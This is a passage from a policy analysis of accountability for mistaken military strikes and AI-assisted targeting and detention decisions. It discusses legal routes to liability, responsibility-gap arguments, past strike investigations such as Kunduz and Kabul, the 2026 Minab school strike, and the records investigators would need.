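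Her second reply is reasonable if officials do disagree with the software, but automation bias makes them less likely to. Her other replies are weaker for internment, because the law requires a finding that this particular person poses a threat serious enough to make internment necessary. A statistical prediction can be a reason to investigate someone, but it does not establish that the person poses such a threat. A detainee can also change a judge's mind with a new fact, but that fact can change the score only if the model takes that kind of information as an input.

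Deeks raised a more promising possibility. An army could release anyone with a low threat score unless an official made a compelling case for holding them. The software could not keep anyone detained by itself. But someone whom the army wrongly releases may kill people, so commanders need to decide beforehand how much of that risk to accept. Officials may also start to treat the lack of a low score as evidence of danger.

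Software could help reviewers without predicting anyone's behaviour. It could list every detainee whose review is late, whose file depends on a single informant, or whose informant has since withdrawn the accusation. A mistake in that list would waste some of the board's time, but nobody would lose their liberty because of it.

For tools that do make predictions, Hackett and Comninos suggest "shadow testing". The software runs alongside real cases, but the people deciding them do not see its output, which experts assess afterwards. This protects detainees from an untested system, but the results are difficult to interpret. Testers have some evidence that a high score was wrong if the army releases the person, who then lives quietly, but they never learn whether it was wrong if the army keeps the person interned. Testers should therefore also give experienced reviewers a sample of the internees'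 files, without the scores, to look for evidence that the army overlooked.

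## Holding decision-makers to account after harm

A review board can free a farmer whom soldiers detained by mistake, but nobody can undo a mistaken strike. A state can still find out who was at fault, punish anyone who committed an offence and compensate the survivors. The law provides four routes to accountability, which differ mainly in what someone has to prove.

| Route | Who answers | What someone must prove | Possible result |
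|---|---|---|---|
| Personal criminal liability | Whoever ordered or carried out the attack | Usually, that they meant to attack civilians | Prison |
| Command responsibility | The commander | That subordinates committed a crime, and that the commander knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it | Prison |
| Military discipline | Anyone in uniform | That they neglected a duty | Anything from counselling to a court martial |
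| State responsibility | The state | That its forces broke international law | Compensation or an apology |

State responsibility is the easiest to establish because it doesn't require finding an individual guilty. A rule dating from the 1907 Hague Convention on land war makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, so it cannot excuse an unlawful strike by blaming the software. But the rule is hard to enforce. Most courts will not hear a claim against a foreign state over combat, and the main US law on compensating foreigners for damage by American forces also excludes combat. Victims' families usually depend on condolence payments, which the Pentagon makes without admitting liability.

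### Honest mistakes and criminal law

Suppose the invented brigade's software gives a farm lorry a score of 97 per cent and a second sensor wrongly confirms that it is a launcher. The watch officer spends six minutes on the file and approves the strike, which kills the driver. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally. The officer intended to attack a launcher and so did not commit that crime. The same would be true if a human analyst had mislabelled the lorry.

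The Minab school strike may still have been unlawful. Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, distinguishes a breach of the law of armed conflict from a war crime. If the brigade could easily have checked a newer image, it failed to take a feasible precaution, and the state is responsible for the breach. But a conviction under the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence would not be enough.

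Some judges have applied a less demanding standard for guilt. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. It held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly. By that standard, an officer might be guilty if they saw that the two sensors disagreed and approved the strike to clear the queue.

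Naming an officer in an order beforehand shows who was responsible for the decision, but it is not evidence that the officer knew the supposed launcher was a lorry. Making named officers criminally liable regardless of what they knew would be a bad idea, because it would imprison careful people and lead others to refuse almost everything.

Discipline is a more realistic route. Article 92 of the US military's legal code punishes dereliction of duty, even when it results from negligence. A prosecutor has to show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to carry it out. According to Just Security, the article applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian analyst or a supplier's engineer.

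### What a commander should have known

Command responsibility lets a court convict a commander who took no direct part in a crime. Article 87 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their control. Article 86 makes superiors liable if they knew of a breach, or had information from which they should have inferred it, and did not do everything feasible to stop or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute uses the broader phrase "should have known" for military commanders. The United States has joined neither treaty, but it hanged the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1946 under an early version of the doctrine, and the Pentagon's law-of-war manual accepts the principle.

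The first element, a crime by a subordinate, is the biggest obstacle when software makes an error. Software cannot commit a crime, and the watch officer who made an honest mistake did not commit one either, so there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. Treating an autonomous weapon as a kind of subordinate, as some lawyers have suggested, doesn't solve the problem, because a machine has no criminal intent.

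The commander must also have effective control over the offenders, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish what they do. The brigade commander has this control over the watch officers but not over the company that trained the model or the agency that supplied the map.

A commander's knowledge is harder to prove. Suppose a test report states that version 4.2 mistakes snow-covered lorries for launchers. If the commander read the report, they knew about the fault. If it sat unread in the brigade's files, they could still be held responsible, because the Yugoslav tribunal held that information only had to be available to a commander. ICC judges have gone further and read "should have known" as a duty to find out. If only the supplier knew, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander had some reason to ask.

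But the legal test concerns knowledge of crimes, and all of this is knowledge about software. A commander who knows of the snow problem and uses the software in snow knows that accidents are likely. If the officers honestly believe the labels, they commit no crime, and the commander escapes this form of liability however clear the warning was. If the officers also know that the labels are worthless in snow and approve strikes anyway, a court that accepts recklessness could find that they committed crimes and that the commander should have foreseen them. This gives commanders a perverse incentive to keep test reports from the people who approve strikes, though a commander who did that could at least be charged with dereliction.

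A prosecutor could instead accuse the commander directly. In the earlier woodland example, 26 per cent of the software's recommendations were wrong. If the brigade carried out ten such strikes and caught none of the errors, the chance of hitting at least one wrong target would be 95 per cent. The Rome Statute treats a consequence as intended if someone knows it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and a 95 per cent chance comes close to that. However, courts judge attacks one at a time, and the crime is directing an attack at civilians, not running a process that sometimes hits them. A conviction on this basis would go considerably beyond existing cases.

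The last element is a failure to take necessary and reasonable measures. Once the brigade confirms that it has hit a lorry, the commander has much better notice than a test report could give, and should pause the software or require another check. Which measures are reasonable depends on what the commander can do. In 2018 ICC appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on his ability to investigate troops in another country.

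### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think learning machines create a problem that better criminal laws could not fix. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only to the extent that they can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it behaves, and an operator who ignores the manual takes on the blame. But a machine that learns in use follows rules that neither wrote or can predict. Matthias concluded that blaming either would be unjust, so society must give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

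Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that the programmers are not to blame if they warned the army about the risk, or if the aircraft's choices no longer follow from their code. Blaming the commander is unfair, because the commander neither made the choice nor could predict it. Punishing the aircraft is pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believed that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

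The premise about prediction is weaker than it looks. A commander may not know which lorry the software will mislabel but still know that it mislabels lorries in snow. Similarly, most people would blame an owner who let a dog with a history of biting run loose, even though the owner could not predict whom it would bite. The premise is strongest for a fault that careful testing would have missed. It is weaker if a model changes only when engineers install an update, because an official can test the update and refuse it.

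Sparrow's list of candidates is also too short, because it leaves out the official who approved the aircraft, the commander who decided how many people would supervise it, and the state. Their shares of the blame may be small and hard to separate, but that is an old problem in large organisations and does not show that nobody was at fault.

The moral premise, that a way of fighting is unjust if it causes deaths for which no one is to blame, is the hardest to settle. Shells malfunction and pilots make honest mistakes in every war, so the premise would rule out most weapons. Sparrow could fairly reply that a shell malfunction is an accident, whereas an army that fields a machine it cannot predict has chosen to make such deaths routine.

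Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) compares robots with other engineered products. Society decides how reliable a bridge has to be, and engineers are to blame if they build one below that standard. Similarly, an army could set a tolerable failure rate for a weapon and hold people responsible for fielding one that exceeds it. No one would be to blame for a death within that rate, but someone would still be accountable for the rate itself. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes that states should pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual acted wilfully. Payment would help families more than a failed prosecution, though rich states might treat it as a running cost.

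In the brigade, the accountability gap is mostly legal. An officer approves every target, while other people choose the software, the limits and the workload. Investigators could usually find someone who did their job badly, but they would be much less likely to find someone who had committed a crime.

### Kunduz, Kabul and the aid convoy in Gaza

Armed forces have often dealt with mistaken strikes in which AI played no known part. Three of these cases show what usually happens to the people involved.

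In October 2015 a US AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early, without a full briefing and without a list of protected sites loaded. When their targeting system pointed to an open field, they picked the hospital because it seemed to fit a description they had received by radio. Just before firing, they sent its coordinates to a headquarters that had the hospital on its no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match.

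US investigators found that some of those involved had unintentionally broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. Penalties ranged from counselling and retraining to removal from command, and nobody faced criminal charges. The Pentagon offered about $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury.

On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Analysts had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours, believing he was preparing a bomb attack. The Pentagon defended the strike until *The New York Times* showed that he had probably been loading water containers. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, then said he was "fully responsible for this strike and this tragic outcome".

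The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of law. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before launch, though the inspector general thought the child was easy to miss in real time. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted a recommendation that nobody be punished. The recommendation came from McKenzie, who had accepted full responsibility, and another general.

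Israel acted faster after its drones hit three World Central Kitchen cars in Gaza on 1 April 2024, killing seven aid workers. The charity had coordinated its route with the army, but the officers directing the strike believed Hamas gunmen were in the cars. Within four days the army dismissed a colonel and a major and reprimanded three more senior commanders, including the head of Southern Command. It said the strikes had seriously violated its procedures. When an Australian government adviser, Mark Binskin, reported in August 2024, the army's lawyers were still considering whether there should be a criminal investigation.

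The speed may be partly due to the victims' nationalities. Six of the seven were foreigners, including citizens of Britain, Australia, Poland and the United States. Their governments demanded answers, which is help that Palestinian families have rarely had.

### How the school at Minab became a target

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents. The next missile hit that room. Just Security describes three hits, while Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) describes two. In July, AP (2026) reported that the number of munitions had still not been established.

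Reported death tolls also vary. Early reports put the toll at about 175, but the local prosecutor's final count was 156, including 73 boys, 47 girls and 26 teachers, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. Iranian state media have reported 182.

Between 2013 and 2016, someone fenced the building off from the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls pink and blue. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled it military, and Central Command officers reportedly relied on that label to produce coordinates without checking it against newer images.

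Decision-makers had reasons to check the school's target label before the Minab strike. A letter from U.S. Senator Tim Kaine cites reports that an analyst questioned the label as early as 2019, and that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays CNN's finding that the military's target-development software displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they needed targets quickly for the start of the war.

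### What is known about AI's role

Official accounts of the error behind the U.S. strike on a school in Iran have differed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed human failure (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*). In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation had found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI.

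Both could be correct. The wrong label was years older than the targeting software US forces used in Iran, so AI probably did not create it. But if the software took in the DIA's label and ranked the building as a target, it would have made an old mistake look like a new finding, a possibility Just Security also raises. An officer might then have counted the database and the software as two sources when both relied on the same label.

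The public still doesn't know which system the investigators meant, what it recommended, or whether anyone would have checked the building without it. "Overreliance" could mean that officers accepted a ranking without reading the file, or that planners assumed the software had already removed stale targets. Each failure would call for a different remedy and put different people at fault. The warnings complicate the story further, because the software apparently worked in at least one respect and people overruled it.

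### Who has answered for Minab

Bloomberg found that Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike, according to DeCamp. On 10 March the White House said that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. Three days later Reuters reported that the Pentagon had raised the level of the inquiry (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Pentagon elevates investigation into Iran school strike*). The Pentagon gave the job to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named.

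That general submitted findings in April, Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Central Command then kept them. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported that its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, called the investigation "complex" in May and said it was near its end. About a month later, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." In a letter of 13 July 2026, U.S. senators demanded the complete investigation and a plan to prevent another such strike. By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers had told staff that the report would stay private until after the elections on 3 November, although it had been almost finished for months.

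Cohen also reports that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official said the independent investigation replaced this stage, since agencies involved in the strike should not investigate it. That is a fair reason to stop the DIA from deciding who was at fault, but its analysts could still have supplied evidence. The decision to share witnesses' accounts with only a handful of officers is harder to defend, because commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have learned from those accounts.

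Analysts also had a reason to be cautious. A year earlier, the DIA had contradicted the president by assessing that US strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

Lawyers and investigators disagree about how serious the breach was. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to Crust News, a UN fact-finding mission went further in September, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime and saying that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need. The State Department rejected the report as not credible.

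Just Security, working from the preliminary findings, thought a war crimes case unlikely because nobody in the chain seemed to know the building was a school. It also doubted that command responsibility would apply unless commanders had consciously disregarded clear information. But the Rome Statute sets that test for civilian superiors, such as a defence secretary who is not acting as a military commander. For an admiral, the test is "should have known", which is easier to meet because warnings were ignored. A prosecutor would still have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime. Ignoring general warnings about old intelligence suggests negligence, and perhaps recklessness if someone knew this particular file was doubtful. The ICC is unlikely to decide the matter, since neither the United States nor Iran has joined it and Washington could veto a UN Security Council referral.

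A dereliction charge looks more plausible. Officers had a duty to verify targets, and a warning on the screen would be good evidence that they knew about that duty. The military would have to find out who dismissed the warning and whether a superior told them to. Most offences under the US military code have a five-year time limit, so it may be too late to charge anyone over the original 2019 objection, but not over recent revalidations.

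As of mid-October the administration had not publicly admitted responsibility for the strike, and no charge, reprimand or dismissal over it had been made public. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, had introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, partly over the dismantling of the programme to reduce civilian harm. Impeachment can remove an official from office, but it would not establish who dismissed the warnings.

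### The records an investigator needs

Investigators can answer that kind of question only if someone kept the right records. For a strike by the invented brigade, they would need the following:

| Record | What it could settle | Who should keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The target file, with every edit, objection and revalidation | Who doubted the label, and when | The agency that maintains the file |
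| Orders, delegations and watch handovers | Who had authority, and within what limits | The brigade, with a copy at a higher headquarters |
| The software version, settings and test reports | Whether anyone had documented the fault | The office that bought the software, as well as the supplier |
| The screen as the officer saw it, including dismissed warnings | What a careful officer would have noticed | A server that the brigade cannot edit |
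| Approval times, messages and radio traffic | How long the review took, and who objected | The same server |
| The munition's video, flight data and commands | Whether an abort was still possible | The operator's unit, with a copy sent the same day |
| Training results and staffing | Whether the officer had the skill and time to refuse | The brigade and the training command |
| Damage assessments, and photographs and testimony from residents | What the munition hit, and whom it killed | Investigators outside the brigade's command |

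The brigade has to store the images and outputs as well as the model. Some models give different answers to the same input, so an analyst who later runs an old image through version 4.2 may not get the original output. Cost doesn't justify deleting any of this. At 50 megabytes each, the brigade's 240 recommendations a day would take up about 4.4 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Video would need more space, but the brigade could keep it only for strikes and aborted attacks.

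Both Senate bills would require logs, but a weapon's log of the kind in the HALO Act would not include an analyst's objection from seven years earlier. Who controls the records matters as much as what they contain. At Minab, the interviews and findings existed by April, but the command whose strike was under investigation controlled who could read them. After any credible report of civilian deaths, the records should automatically be protected from deletion and a full copy sent to an inspector general.

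### Whether naming someone in advance has helped

None of these four strikes shows that naming a person beforehand changed the outcome. McKenzie's responsibility for the Kabul strike was never in doubt, but nobody was punished. After Kunduz and the attack on the aid convoy, investigators worked out who had done what, and the armies disciplined people without relying on an advance designation like the one in S. 4656. The head of Central Command is publicly known, but that has not led to a public account of Minab.

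This evidence is thin because none of the forces had tried what the bill proposes, which is to identify decision-makers to Congress before an AI system's first use. Refused strikes would not lead to an inquiry, so the evidence also leaves out those that a named officer refused because they knew they would be held to account.

Naming the responsible person in advance would probably help most in disciplinary cases. Suppose a brigade's order makes one captain responsible for rechecking every building label more than a year old, and the captain signs it. If the brigade then hits a school because of an old label, the signature proves that the captain had a duty and knew about it. Investigators would only have to establish whether the captain neglected it. If the captain had 3,000 labels to check and no staff, the fault would lie with the commander who assigned the work. The order should name that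 commander too, so that the captain doesn't become a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

Identifying the decision-makers is of little use if they or their superiors can withhold the findings. Congress could require the Pentagon to give the armed services committees its report, finished or not, within 120 days of any strike that may have killed ten or more civilians, and to publish an unclassified version a month later. For the Minab strike, the report to the committees would have been due on 28 June.
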